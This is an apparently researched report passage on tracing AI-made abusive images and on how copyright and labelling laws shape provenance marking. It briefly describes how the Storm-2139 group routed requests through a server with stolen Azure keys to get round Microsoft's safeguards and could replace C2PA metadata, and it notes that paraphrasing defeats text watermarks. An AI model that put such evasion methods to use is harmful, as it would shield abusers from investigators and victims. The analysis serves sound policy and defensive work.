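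According to the complaint, the group's users sent their prompts through an intermediate server, which added a stolen key and passed each request to Microsoft. Microsoft's account records therefore pointed to the victims of the theft, including companies in Pennsylvania and New Jersey. The server saved each finished picture and returned it to the user. The saved pictures still carried Microsoft's C2PA metadata. The group's software could replace this metadata with its own, though Microsoft does not allege that it did so for every picture. In a May 2025 article, Microsoft reported that Content Credentials had helped investigators establish the origin of many of the images they found.

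The metadata linked the pictures to Microsoft's tool, but other evidence identified the people. After Microsoft seized one of the group's websites under a court order, members began blaming one another online and emailing tips to Microsoft's lawyers. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* reproduces a post in which an anonymous user mocks a member known as "Fiz" for revealing his real first name on two programming sites. By February 2025 Microsoft had named four defendants, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam, whom its complaint says it identified through investigation and court-ordered disclosure. It knew only the online names of four of the people who had allegedly generated harmful images.

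Microsoft sued under section 1201 of the DMCA, which prohibits people from breaking digital locks on copyrighted works. The copyrighted work was Microsoft's Azure software, not the pictures. Microsoft also relied on laws against computer intrusion and trademark misuse. The metadata field that identified its service contained a registered Microsoft trademark, so someone who does not own a picture may still own a trademark in its metadata. A victim depicted in one of the pictures could not have used any of these claims.

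The table compares these cases. Only Strahler's ended in a conviction, and the rest are allegations.

| Case | How it came to notice | What identified the suspect | Did a mark help? | Did ownership matter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simon Tuck, charged | Threats and false reports against people he knew | The FBI already suspected him when it sought his prompts | None reported | No |
| Forum administrator, charged | Undercover work on the forums | Personal details he gave an agent | None reported | No |
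| Storm-2139, civil suit | Misuse of stolen access keys | Court-ordered disclosure and Microsoft's own investigation, with tips from members | Yes, manifests showed which tool had made many images | Only Microsoft's rights in its own software and trademarks |
| James Strahler, convicted | A victim's complaint to police | His admission, then his phone | None reported | No |
| Cornelius Shannon, charged | Albums on an adult website | A profile picture and driving licence records | None reported | No |
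| Arturo Hernandez, charged | Albums on an adult website | Usernames, an email address and a network address | None reported | No |
| Steven Anderegg, charged | Images he allegedly sent to a minor | Images and evidence of prompts on his devices tied him to them | None reported | No |

### Where tracing stalls

Investigators found someone in all of these cases, so the cases cannot show how often tracing succeeds. They also overrepresent careless and prolific offenders. Beck points out that the Act has so far been used against people who posted on a huge scale or carried on after police intervened, and that it is unclear how well it will work against a single fake by a former boyfriend or a classmate. Someone who makes one picture of a restaurant kitchen, posts it from a new account and never mentions it again would probably not appear in the table.

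The clearest account of a stalled investigation comes from a class action against SpaceXAI (called xAI until July 2026), the company behind Grok. Michigan Public's *Class action suit against AI makers over deepfake child sexual abuse material* (2026) reports the claim of a Wyoming woman, Jane Doe 4, who alleges that her stepfather used Grok to make about 7,000 sexual images and videos from one photograph of her as a child. She alleges that the company sent NCMEC a single report, which included none of the images, and withheld the stepfather's network address although officials asked for it several times. Police eventually found and charged him, but he died soon afterwards, so no court tested the evidence. SpaceXAI did not respond to a request for comment.

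If the allegations are right, the provider had the address that investigators needed and did not pass it on. More broadly, NCMEC said in March 2026 that many companies send large numbers of reports without "sufficient or actionable information" because the law did not require them to include it.

SpaceXAI's own figures suggest that most reports do not quickly lead to an arrest. Maruf (2026), in *Elon Musk’s xAI sues user over allegedly creating child sexual abuse materials*, quotes the company as saying that in 2026 it had suspended 52,222 accounts and made 73,604 reports to NCMEC, which led to at least 244 arrests. That is about one arrest for every 300 reports, but it is not a success rate, since one person can be the subject of many reports, some investigations are unfinished, and the company may not hear about every arrest.

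The figures come from a lawsuit that xAI brought in July against Terry Harwood, a user who also faces criminal charges in South Carolina. xAI is suing for breach of its terms of service, so its claim does not depend on who owns the images. The Next Web's *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* (2026) quotes the allegation that Harwood opened several accounts "using false identities". False account details do not identify the user, so investigators have to rely on payment and network records.

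Sometimes investigators cannot identify the tool. In Connecticut Public's *Law enforcement is trying to combat abusive AI* (2026), Kolina Koltai, a researcher at the investigative group Bellingcat, explains that it is extremely difficult to know which service someone used without their device or browsing history. Many companies sell "nudify" services, which turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes, and they often buy several web addresses so they can stay online if they lose one. Some of these apps run on open-weight models. The class action alleges that an app used against three teenagers in Tennessee relied on Stability AI's image tools. If so, Stability AI would usually have no log of the prompts.

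Authorities have also seized websites. In September 2026, the Manhattan District Attorney's Office announced that it had seized the domains of 12 sites that had published fake pornography of about 1,200 people (*Manhattan D.A.'s Office Seizes Domains Of 12 Illegal Websites*, 2026). Earlier, Italian officials had told American investigators about a site that published fake nudes of famous women, which led to what the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States Seizes Domain Names Publishing Nude Digital Forgeries* describes as the first domain seizure under the Take It Down Act. French police arrested a man who had allegedly helped to run the sites involved. Closing a site limits the harm to everyone depicted on it but does not by itself reveal who made each picture.

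Public records do not make up for the missing cases. In the AI Incident Database, a catalogue of harms involving AI, *Incident 1448* (2026) names Strahler as the person who used the technology. It identifies the system only in general terms such as "Deepfake technology", although prosecutors counted more than 100 models on his phone. The entry has fields for the people harmed, the date and the type of risk, but none for a manifest or watermark, or for how police found the suspect. Editors added a timeline and the number of albums to the entry on Hernandez, but these do not show where the images came from either. Nobody can therefore use the database to work out what share of harmful items investigators traced, or how often a manifest or watermark helped.

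### An account identifier in every output

Some researchers want to hide the user's identity in the content itself, so that investigators could find the account even after the provider had deleted the prompt. Guan, Arosemena and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Accountable AI-Generated Content on Social Platforms*, designed a system of this kind for images:

1. When a user generates a picture, the provider turns the user's identifier into a short message and signs it with a private key.
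2. Software hides the signature, or a short code derived from it, in the picture.
3. After someone posts the picture, a classifier examines it together with its caption and judges whether the combination is harmful.
4. If the classifier flags the post, the system decodes the hidden message and looks up the user. Otherwise it leaves the message alone.

The researchers compared five ways of hiding the message. Replacing the last binary digit of the picture's blue values can hide a lot of data, but the message is easily damaged. A faint noise pattern spread across the picture survived blurring best. The paper's most prominent figure, a score of 0.99, means that the classifier would score a randomly chosen harmful post higher than a randomly chosen harmless one about 99% of the time, and does not measure tracing. The tests used existing captioned images in place of AI-generated ones, so the system's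 accuracy at naming users on a real social network is unknown.

The noise method appears to carry only 32 bits, which allows about 4.3 billion different codes. If a provider with 100 million accounts derived each account's code from its signature, about 2.3% of customers would share a code with someone else. If the detector misread a code at random, the result would match a real customer about once in 43 times. A longer code would make both errors rarer but would be less likely to survive copying.

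Even a correct code can point to the wrong person. In the Storm-2139 case, it would have identified the companies whose keys the group had stolen. If someone opens an account under a false identity, the code would lead to a person who does not exist. Free copying can also cause the code to identify the wrong person. In the researchers' example, a harmless generated street scene becomes a threat when someone posts it with the caption "I know your address". If that person had saved the picture from a stranger's page, the code would identify the stranger.

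Supporters can reply that a code should only start an inquiry, as a car's number plate does, and that police would still have to find out who was using the account. This is reasonable if police check the account's logins before they act, but much less reassuring if a platform suspends accounts automatically.

The privacy objection is that people who have harmed no one would also be traceable. Every copy of a cartoon mocking a president, for example, would permanently carry a pointer to the person who made it. Jennifer Lynch of the Electronic Frontier Foundation already thinks that AI companies should collect much less data about their users, as heise reports, and permanent identifiers would go in the opposite direction. Guan and colleagues reply that their system decodes only the posts that the classifier flags. But that limit is a software rule that whoever controls the decoder could ignore,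 and a government could press for a broad definition of "harmful".

A better safeguard would be to give each picture a random number that means nothing outside the provider's records. Strangers could not then tell that two pictures came from the same account, and the provider could refuse to look up a number without a court order. But the provider would have to keep its table of numbers, which again raises the question of how long to keep records.

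Guan and colleagues criticise ordinary provider logs because using them requires the provider's cooperation and because they do not exist when people run models on their own computers. Both criticisms also apply to hidden identifiers. Anderegg could have left the mark out, and nudify services have good reason not to add one. In Jane Doe 4's case, the company allegedly already had the user's network address. Identifiers would be most useful where a mainstream tool made the picture, the forger used his own account, and nobody had a suspect. The rat picture may fit that description, as may many unsolved cases, but the solved cases cannot show how many.

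## How ownership rules change the incentive to label

The restaurateur could quickly trace the rat picture if its maker had labelled it and left the manifest in the file. Forgers will not do that, but most people who use AI tools have nothing to hide, and if they all labelled their work, unlabelled fakes would stand out more. Ownership law could affect how many people do so, because in the United States, saying that AI made part of a work also means saying that nobody owns that part.

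### What applicants have to disclose

The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Registration Guidance* (2023) requires people who apply to register a work to disclose AI-generated content and to exclude it from their claim unless the amount is trivial. Applicants describe the human contribution in one field of the form and list the AI-generated material under "Material Excluded", with a phrase such as "background images generated by artificial intelligence". Those who don't know what to write can state that the work contains AI material, and an examiner will contact them.

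The U.S. Copyright Office denies that requiring applicants to exclude AI-generated material from their claims is a penalty for using AI. In its brief against Jason Allen, it compares him to someone who publishes an old novel with new illustrations and must exclude the novel's text. The comparison is legally fair, but the two applicants have different incentives to disclose. The publisher gains little by keeping quiet because an examiner can easily find out that the novel is old. An artist may gain more, since often only the artist knows which parts of a picture came from a prompt.

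*The Law and Economics of Generative AI and Copyright* (Cooper, Martens and colleagues, 2025) points out that accurate disclosure puts artists in an odd position. AI features are now ordinary buttons in music and image software, and copyright may cover a song's lyrics but not its drum part. To disclose accurately, artists would have to log every use of those features, and the log would only reduce what they own. The paper also describes an artist who finds an old hard drive full of work and can't remember how it was made. It predicts that the artist will deny having used AI, because that answer secures full rights. The paper offers no measurements to support this prediction, but the artist seems to have little reason to do otherwise.

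Even an honest copyright registration would help an investigator very little. The applicant's statement about AI material is in the Copyright Office's records, not in the picture, and it need not name the tool. The Office asks only for a brief description of the AI-generated material excluded from the claim, and it tells applicants not to list an AI product or its maker as an author merely because they used it. Someone who makes a picture entirely from a prompt has nothing to register, so there would usually be no entry.

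A label on the picture itself is more useful for tracing, and ownership rules also affect whether people add one. If an illustrator labels a poster "made with AI", people who copy AI work because they believe it has no copyright will conclude that they can probably sell copies of it. If she doesn't label it, most of them will assume that she owns it. She therefore has a reason to leave the label off even if she never intends to register a copyright.

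### What happens to applicants who leave AI out

Allen applied to register "Théâtre D'opéra Spatial" on 21 September 2022, naming himself as the sole author. He excluded no part of the work from his claim and did not mention AI. The Copyright Office found out because the picture was famous and it already knew the work from the Colorado State Fair, according to The Fashion Law's *Copyright Office Doubles Down on AI Authorship Stance in the Midjourney Case* (2026). When an examiner asked for his prompts, Allen declined to provide them and instead described them in general terms.

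Allen credited his fair entry to "Jason M. Allen via Midjourney", where the tool was part of the story, but he did not mention Midjourney on his copyright application, where doing so would have narrowed his claim. That fits the incentive, though it does not prove a motive. The Copyright Office published its guidance on AI almost six months after he applied, and at the time he could have believed that his prompts made him the author of everything, as he still argues in court.

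The omission did him little harm, since the Office offered to register his own alterations, which was no worse than an applicant who had disclosed everything would have received. The result was similar for Kristina Kashtanova, who had not disclosed that Midjourney made the images in the comic *Zarya of the Dawn*. The Office replaced the original registration with a narrower one, about what an honest application would have produced.

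Harsher penalties exist, but they require proof of what the applicant knew. A court can disregard a registration if the applicant knowingly gave inaccurate information and the truth would have led the Office to refuse it. In 2022 the Supreme Court held that "knowingly" here requires actual awareness or wilful blindness. Knowingly making a false statement about an important fact in an application is also a crime. The U.S. Department of Justice's *1856. Copyrights -- False Representations -- 17 U.S.C. § 506(e)* puts the maximum fine at $2,500 and notes that private parties cannot sue over the offence.

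The chance of discovering undisclosed AI use is probably low for obscure works. The Office receives about half a million applications a year and relies on what applicants tell it. By January 2026 it had registered thousands of AI-assisted works. If there were 5,000, they would be about 0.4% of the applications filed since the guidance appeared. Either people who use AI rarely register their work or many of them don't mention it, and the total isn't enough to tell which. The risk rises when a work becomes valuable, because anyone the owner sues has a good reason to look for undisclosed AI use.

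### Chinese courts and the value of records

In China an artist can have the opposite reason to keep records. In *Li v. Liu* (2023), a man made a series of pictures with the image generator Stable Diffusion and posted them on a social platform. Someone else removed the visible watermark with his user details from one of them and used the picture to illustrate an article. The Beijing Internet Court ruled for the picture's creator. According to Cooper and colleagues, the judges found enough intellectual investment and personal expression for copyright protection in his prompts and his adjustments to the settings.

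As evidence, he showed the court which prompts and settings he had used and how changing them changed the picture. He had also tagged the post as an AI illustration. The judges approved, and said that good faith and the public's right to know require people to make their use of AI clear. The label did not stop him from winning. The court also found that removing his mark had infringed his right to be named as the author. American law would have given him no such claim, because nobody would have owned the picture.

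In a case it publicised in 2025, the same court later rejected a copyright claim over an AI-generated picture of a cat pendant because the claimant could not produce the original records of how it was made and offered a reconstruction instead. An artist in Beijing who thinks a picture might be valuable therefore has a reason to save her prompts, settings and drafts as she works. Those are some of the records that someone tracing the picture would want.

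The effect on tracing is still limited. A claimant shows the records to a judge after a dispute has started, and copyright law doesn't require them to be included in the file that circulates. Lawsuits also help only people who want to be identified, and the maker of a fake nude will not sue the people who repost it. Chinese rulings differ on how much prompting is enough for copyright, so an artist with complete records can still lose a case.

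### What an AI label costs with an audience

Copyright is only one reason to avoid labelling. People may also think less of someone who admits to using AI. Schilke and Reimann (2025), in *The transparency dilemma*, tested this in thirteen experiments. They described the same person or firm to different participants, told only some of them that AI had been used, and asked them all how much they trusted the person or firm. The people described included professors, job applicants, analysts and artists.

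Disclosing AI use reduced trust every time. Students trusted a professor who disclosed using AI for grading about 16% less, investors trusted a firm that disclosed using it in advertising about 18% less, and clients trusted a graphic designer who disclosed using it about 20% less. Gentler wording, such as adding that a person had checked the work, did not remove the effect. It made no difference whether the disclosure was voluntary or compulsory. Schilke and Reimann attribute the loss of trust to a feeling that using AI is not a legitimate way to do the job.

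In the same research, people were trusted less when someone else exposed their use of AI than when they disclosed it themselves. To keep trust, then, people are better off disclosing only if they expect to be found out. Participants were mostly reacting to short descriptions of strangers, and a client who has worked with a designer for years may care much less.

People who trust a work less because it is labeled as AI-made don't always pay less for it. In another 2025 experiment, Martin Abel, an economist at Bowdoin College, and his colleague Reed Johnson had ChatGPT write a short story in the style of the novelist Jason Brown. More than 650 people read the first half. Half of them knew that AI had written it, and the others believed that Brown had. Those who knew rated the story lower, but they gave up as much of their payment and time as the others to read the ending. Afterwards, almost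 40% of participants said they would have paid less for an AI story. People's stated reactions to a label may therefore exaggerate how much it costs the seller. One experiment with one story can't settle this, though, and a reader who wants to know how a plot ends is quite different from a client choosing an illustrator.

The wording of the label also matters. Trattner and colleagues found that a provenance label on news images raised trust, but the label showed where an image came from, not that a machine had made it.

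### How often people say nothing

The best evidence on undisclosed AI use comes from journalism. A 2025 audit of American newspapers by Russell and colleagues ran the detector Pangram on 186,000 articles published online that summer by about 1,500 papers. It flagged roughly 9% as partly or fully AI-generated, with higher rates at small local papers and on subjects such as the weather. The researchers then read 100 of the flagged articles and found that five mentioned AI.

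With a sample of 100, the true disclosure rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 11%. People may also have written some of the flagged articles, but Pangram's false positive rate on long, clean text is far too low to explain 95 articles without a disclosure.

Copyright probably explains little of this silence. A weather report is worth almost nothing the next day, so a local paper has little reason to protect its exclusive rights in one. More likely, editors worry about how readers would react, or have never thought about disclosure. Evidence from three national papers fits this explanation. Their opinion articles were 6.4 times as likely as their news articles to contain AI text, and many of these ran under the names of prominent people, whose main concern would be embarrassment. If this explanation is right, changing who owns AI text would not make newspapers much more open about using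 it.

### When hiding pays

A small model with invented figures shows when ownership can and can't change the decision to label. An illustrator makes a poster with AI. Exclusive rights to it are worth 30 to her because nobody else can sell copies. Labeling it as AI-made costs her 10 in lost customers. If she hides her use of AI, there is a 10% chance that someone finds out, and she then loses the exclusive rights plus another 150 from any fine and the damage to her reputation.

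If copyright does not protect AI work, hiding gives her

30 − 0.1 × (30 + 150) = 12

on average. She keeps the 30 as long as everyone assumes that she drew the poster. If she labels it, she loses the exclusivity and the customers, and ends up with −10. So she hides.

Now suppose the law protects AI work, but only if the maker discloses the AI. Hiding it is still worth 12, because her false claim to protection still fails if she is caught. Labelling is worth 30 − 10 = 20, so she labels.

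The restaurateur's rival has no use for exclusive rights in the rat picture, and a label would cost him 100 because nobody would believe the picture. Hiding its AI origin costs him 0.1 × 150 = 15 on average under either rule, so he hides it.

| Who decides | Ownership rule | Value of hiding | Value of labelling | Labelling pays if the chance of being caught exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrator | AI work unprotected | 12 | −10 | 22% |
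| Illustrator | Protected only if disclosed | 12 | 20 | 5.6% |
| Rival with the rat picture | Either | −15 | −100 | 67% |

The last column shows the chance of being caught at which the two values are equal. For the illustrator under the American rule, 30 − 180q = −10 gives q = 22%. Ownership changes her threshold a lot but does not change the rival's.

The result depends on the penalty. Without the 150 penalty, hiding under the conditional rule is worth 30 − 0.1 × 30 = 27, which beats the 20 from labelling, and she would label only if the chance of discovery reached one in three. Under the American rule, no chance of discovery would be high enough to make her label, because even certain exposure would only remove the exclusivity she would lose by labelling anyway. Allen and Kashtanova were close to this position.

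The incentive also depends on how the audience reacts to a label. If a label cost the illustrator 18 or more, she would hide her use of AI under both rules. If it cost nothing, as the short-story experiment suggests it sometimes might, she would still hide it under the American rule, but only because of ownership.

Most real posters also contain some human work. Suppose the illustrator's own drawing accounts for part of the 30, and she keeps that part whether she discloses the AI or someone catches her. Under American law, she is then better off labelling once her share exceeds about 24, or four fifths of the value. The rule therefore discourages disclosure more as the AI's share grows. An artist who drew only the border has a lot to lose by disclosing, while one who used AI to clean up a drawing has little.

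The model leaves out people who do not care about exclusivity, and they may be the majority. Someone who posts a generated joke for friends gains nothing from owning it, so the ownership rule does not affect whether she labels it. That depends on the audience, any penalty and whether the app adds the label for her.

### No direct test so far

No study seems to have measured whether ownership rules change how often people label AI content. The trust experiments hold the law constant, and the newspaper audit covers one country at one time. Cooper and colleagues' argument and the model both rest on reasoning about incentives.

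Researchers could test this incentive with a simple experiment. They could ask people to make pictures with an AI tool and sell them on a small artificial market, telling some sellers that buyers may copy any picture with an AI label and others that labelled pictures are protected, and then compare how often each group uses the label. The result would show whether people respond to the incentive when someone explains it to them. It would be weaker evidence about ordinary users, many of whom believe that the terms of service already make them the owners.

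It is hard to isolate the effect of ownership rules on labelling by comparing countries. Britain protects computer-generated works and the United States does not, but British and American illustrators sell on the same websites to the same customers, and few of them have probably heard of section 9(3). In China, national rules now require labels on AI content, so a high rate of labelling there could not be attributed to the courts' view of copyright.

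### Protection in return for disclosure

Under the model's conditional rule, a possible reform, the law would protect AI-assisted work, including the generated parts, if its maker disclosed the use of AI. This would remove the conflict that Cooper and colleagues describe, because the artist's log would secure rights. It would also give honest makers a legal reason to keep a manifest attached. An owner could object if someone removed it, and in the United States a section 1202 claim would no longer fail for lack of a copyright to infringe.

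The law would have to specify what counts as disclosure, because "Made with AI" covers everything from a spelling check to a finished novel. *A Faceted Proposal for Transparent Attribution of AI-Assisted Text Production* (Xexéo, 2026) offers a more exact vocabulary. An author would describe, for a whole document or a single paragraph, what form the AI's involvement took, how the text was generated and how a person reviewed it. A fuller version adds the purpose, the degree of human control and whether prompts and logs survive. Such a record would be useful to courts and investigators. Few people would fill it in for every paragraph unless software did it for them, and Xexéo recommends the short version as the minimum.

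An artist could disclose a little AI use to qualify for protection and understate the rest, and no one could reliably check the disclosure. Cooper and colleagues note that no tool can reliably establish whether a work contains AI material, let alone which parts. Classifiers have improved since then but still struggle with text that a person and a machine produced together.

A broader objection is that protection would harm other people. An image generator can produce thousands of pictures a day. If each one carried exclusive rights, some people would generate as many as possible in order to own them, which Cooper and colleagues call "copy-mining". They could then demand money from artists whose work happened to look similar. More images would be labelled, but there would also be a large number of new owners, many of whom would have contributed only a sentence. A short term of protection,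 or one that covered only exact copies, would reduce the problem, but it would also reduce the 30 that makes the illustrator want to label.

The Berne Convention, which most countries have joined, is also an obstacle. It forbids members to make copyright in foreign works depend on formalities, and compulsory disclosure looks like a formality. A government could reply that purely generated output is not a "work" under the treaty, so it can set any conditions it likes. That argument would not apply to the human-made parts of a mixed work.

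The United States is unlikely to try this soon. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (2025) concluded that existing law can handle these questions. Of more than 10,000 comments on the Office's AI inquiry, about half discussed whether copyright should cover AI output, and the vast majority of those accepted that it should not cover material generated wholly by AI. An easier change would be to increase the penalty for not disclosing AI use on the Office's existing form, for instance by denying any registration for a year to applicants who knowingly left it out. That would affect only the few people who register and would do nothing about forgers.

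### Copyleft licences

Another proposal would keep AI output free to copy, but under the conditions of a copyleft licence. This kind of licence, which free-software programmers invented, lets anyone use and change a work provided that they pass on their own version under the same terms. It could in principle require every later copy to keep its AI label.

Guo, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Copyleft for Alleviating AIGC Copyright Dilemma*, recommend copyleft for AI output mainly to settle ownership disputes. They argue that giving the copyright to the people whose work trained the model, to the model's developer or to its user would hold back the technology, and that it would be better to let everyone share the output on equal terms. They then ran a 22-question survey of the public, in which 211 of the 250 people recruited passed an attention check.

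The answers appeared favourable. About 72% of respondents supported getting authorisation before using AI content, and about 61% wanted loose restrictions or none. About 58% thought copyleft could prevent infringement if developers and users applied it properly. When asked what would happen under copyleft, 185 people chose at least one good outcome and 150 chose at least one bad one.

Participants' understanding was weaker, with only 45% recognising that copyleft does not conflict with copyright. Those who understood this better were less willing to use copyleft. The odds of greater willingness were about a quarter lower with each step towards the correct answer on a five-point scale. This result was only just statistically significant (p = 0.04), but it makes sense, as two participants explained that they disliked having to give away what they had made. Part of the support may therefore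 have come from people who did not realise what they would be giving up. The reported results also do not show whether anyone would label more, because they cover only willingness to use the licence.

The larger problem is that copyleft legally depends on ownership as much as an ordinary licence does, although it uses ownership to keep works free. Guo and colleagues themselves define copyleft as a set of freedoms over copies of copyrighted works, so its terms would be only a request for a picture that nobody owns.

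Guo and colleagues suggest that a copyleft licence would have settled *Li v. Liu* because the defendant would have had to follow its terms. That is plausible because the Beijing court found a copyright that could be licensed. They also say that such a licence would stop the user in *Zarya of the Dawn* from claiming copyright in the images alone. But the US Copyright Office had already refused that claim because no one owned the images, so there was nothing to license.

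Copyleft could still work in the United States for mixed works. If an artist draws a character by hand and uses AI only to animate it, her licence can require anyone who copies the character to keep the label on the video. Someone who wanted to drop the label would have to remove the character too.

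## Requiring marks and labels by law

A copyleft licence can make people keep an AI label only if someone holds copyright in the work. Legislators can instead place a labelling duty on the company that runs the AI tool or on the business that publishes the result, so that the duty covers every output, copyrighted or not.

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires marks and labels. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), labelling a deepfake does not affect whether copyright protects it. An illustrator in Munich therefore loses no rights by labelling a poster, although the label may lead people to assume she has none.

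### What Article 50 requires

Article 50 of the EU AI Act gives providers and deployers different duties. A provider whose tool generates or alters images, sound, video or text must mark the output in a form that software can read and give people a way to detect the mark, so a watermark that only the company can detect does not comply. The marks must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, as far as is technically feasible. Companies outside the EU have the same duty if they offer their tools in the EU.

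A deployer that makes a deepfake must disclose that it is artificial. The definition covers AI-generated or altered images, sound and video that resemble existing people, places, objects or events and would falsely appear authentic. The European Commission takes "existing" to include anything that could plausibly exist. A picture of a rat in a kitchen would therefore count even if the generator had invented the kitchen, but a picture of a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower would not.

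Deployers must also label AI text that they publish to inform the public about matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. A newspaper whose editors check its AI articles can therefore publish them without a label.

Both duties began on 2 August 2026, but an amending law gave providers of tools already on the market until 2 December 2026 to start marking, according to a summary by the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026). Nobody has to mark output generated before 2 August. The same law bans AI systems that make non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material. This ban also took effect on 2 December, according to iMagazine's *AI Act od dziś z nowymi obowiązkami* (2026).

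The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized companies. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could owe up to €300 million, and a start-up with a turnover of €2 million up to €60,000. National market surveillance authorities enforce the rules alongside the Commission's AI Office, and anyone who suspects a violation can complain to an authority.

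The deployer's duty could help the restaurateur. If her rival made the rat picture to benefit his own restaurant, he was probably a deployer, and he broke the law by posting it without a label. She would not have to prove that the picture lost her any customers. But a fine would not compensate her, and the authority would still have to identify him.

### Who and what the duties leave out

The deployer's duty does not apply to people who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes. The European Commission's example is individuals who make personal deepfakes and share them on social media. The man who made the fake nude of his former colleague Dana would therefore have no duty under Article 50 to label it, though criminal law would still apply. In *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained*, Garina (2026) had suggested that the draft guidelines might cover some individuals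 who publish deepfakes on matters of public interest. The final version excludes personal deepfakes on social media without making that exception.

People and companies that only pass content on have no duty either. The Commission "strongly encouraged" platforms and broadcasters to preserve marks and labels, but a social network that strips a manifest from an upload does not violate Article 50. Very large platforms have separate duties to reduce the risks from deepfakes, and marking may be one way to do so.

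Open-source developers who release a complete AI system, such as an image generator with the software that turns a prompt into a picture, must make it mark its output. Article 50 does not apply to those who release only the underlying model, which counts as a component, but the Commission encourages model developers to build in marking anyway.

Some kinds of output need no mark, including computer code, single words, image captions and content that AI has only lightly edited. The Commission also lists translation as a minor change that needs no mark, but Claude's translations still carry Anthropic's watermark. The Commission's guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice may read the Act differently.

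### The Code of Practice

Article 50 does not name a marking method. The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026), which the Commission published on 10 June, sets out methods. The European Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have accepted the code as an adequate way to show compliance. Signing it is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must show that their own methods are good enough.

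Signatories of the Code promise to use two marks on images, sound, video and documents, because Bontcheva and colleagues think no single technique yet meets all four requirements. The first is signed metadata that records whether AI generated or altered the content. IPTC points out that C2PA is the only technology that fits this description, although the Code does not name it. The metadata does not have to name the AI system or its provider, but the signing certificate will usually identify the company.

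The other mark is an invisible watermark. Plain text cannot carry metadata, so it needs only the watermark, and text shorter than 200 tokens (roughly 150 words) needs no mark. The rival's fake review is about fifty words long, so it needs none.

Signatories must also offer a free way to detect their marks. They may charge heavy users if they have fewer than a million monthly users and detection is expensive, but police, journalists, fact-checkers and researchers never pay. Companies may restrict their text detectors to verified experts, as Anthropic and OpenAI already do. The Code also contains two rules that should help victims:

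- On request, the detector must provide a signed copy of the result that includes a hash of the file and the time of the check. The restaurateur could keep it as evidence in case the detector later changes.
- The company must delete the uploaded file as soon as the check is finished, so Dana would have a little less to fear from testing the fake.

By 2 February 2027 signatories must make it easier to check one item against many companies' watermarks. They can adopt a common way for software to send queries to the right detector, add a public signpost that shows which detector to use, or build a shared detector. If this works, the restaurateur will no longer have to visit one company's website after another and will be less likely to get a false hit.

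The promises about durability are harder to assess. Signatories must test their marks against screenshots, cropping, paraphrasing, translation and deliberate attacks, but the Code sets no minimum score, and they may use their own tests until regulators recognise common ones. Paraphrasing already defeats most text watermarks, so the duty to be robust "to the extent technically feasible" may require little for text.

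Fingerprinting and logging are optional, and neither is enough without the other marks. A provider that stores outputs under the Code must let its users control what it logs and for how long, so a forger could ask the provider not to keep the copy that would identify his account. Providers may still keep other records for security or billing, but the Code creates no general duty to log prompts.

### Why the mark does not identify the user

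The Code encourages companies to add details to the signed metadata "without including privacy-sensitive or business-sensitive information". If a user asks to include personal details, or including them is strictly necessary, the company must follow data protection law and should put them in a separate field. An artist who wants credit can therefore still have her name in the file.

While the Code was still a draft, the human rights group WITNESS (2026) asked for a firmer rule that signed metadata should hold no identifying information by default. It argued that people disagree about what counts as personal data in metadata, so companies would apply data protection law inconsistently. The Commission's guidelines go further than the Code in this direction. They treat marking as a record of how the content was made, not who made it, and state that companies should not process information about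 the creator for marking or detection.

A perfectly marked picture gives the restaurateur the first of the four links, from the image to the tool. The link from the tool to an account still depends on records that neither Article 50 nor the Code requires the provider to keep. A hidden account identifier, like the one Guan and colleagues designed, would be hard to reconcile with the guidelines. Even a random number would probably count as personal data if the provider could use it to look up the account.

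The rule protects users who have harmed nobody, and it probably hinders the police little, since investigators in the criminal cases rarely relied on a mark. It hurts the restaurateur more, because she may have no other evidence once the provider has deleted its log.

### Who signed the Code

The European Commission's (2026) list of signatories has 95 names for the provider section and 192 for the deployer section, and some organisations signed both. The providers include Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and Synthesia. The deployers include Bulgari, Getty Images, Iberdrola and Lufthansa.

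SpaceXAI, Midjourney, Stability AI, Adobe, Amazon and Apple are not on the list. Their absence does not show that they are breaking the law, since Article 50 applies to them whether or not they sign, and Adobe was attaching signed manifests long before the Code existed. SpaceXAI's absence matters more to victims because of the allegations about Grok, and Stability AI's does because many people run its image models at home. Black Forest Labs, which also publishes open-weight image models, did sign.

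The number of signatories is a poor measure of how much AI content the Code covers. Lufthansa and Barcelona's provincial council are listed as providers alongside Google, whose tools mark hundreds of millions of items a day.

### California and China

California passed its AI Transparency Act in 2024, and a 2025 amendment delayed its start to 2 August 2026. The act requires providers of generative AI systems with more than a million monthly users to put a hidden disclosure in images, video and sound; text is exempt. As far as feasible, the disclosure must give the provider's name, the system and version, the date and time, and a unique identifier. Providers must also offer an optional visible label and a free public detector that does not reveal personal information. The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts separately, so a year-long violation could cost about $1.8 million.

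From 1 January 2027, the amendment also requires platforms with more than two million monthly users to tell people when a file contains provenance data. These platforms may not knowingly strip that data, as far as is technically feasible. Websites that offer AI systems for download may not knowingly host ones that fail to add the required disclosures. From 2028, makers of new cameras and phones must let users sign what they capture.

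China's labelling measures, in force since 1 September 2025, go furthest. Providers must add a visible label where content could mislead people, and must record in the file's metadata that AI made the content, along with the provider's name or code and a content number. People who post AI content must declare it. Platforms must look for the metadata label, show viewers a notice, and add their own name or code and another content number to the file. If a post has no label or declaration but the platform detects signs of AI, the platform must mark it as suspected AI content. No one may maliciously delete, alter, forge or hide a label, or supply tools to do so.

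The content number contains no name, but separate Chinese rules require AI services of this kind to verify their users' real identities. If a user asks for a file without the visible label, the provider may supply it but must keep a record of the recipient for at least six months. The authorities can therefore often trace a file to a person, who could be a satirist as well as a forger.

| Question | European Union | California | China |
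|---|---|---|---|
| Who must mark? | Providers; professional deployers must label deepfakes and some text | Providers with more than 1 million monthly users, except for text | Providers; users must declare AI content when they post it |
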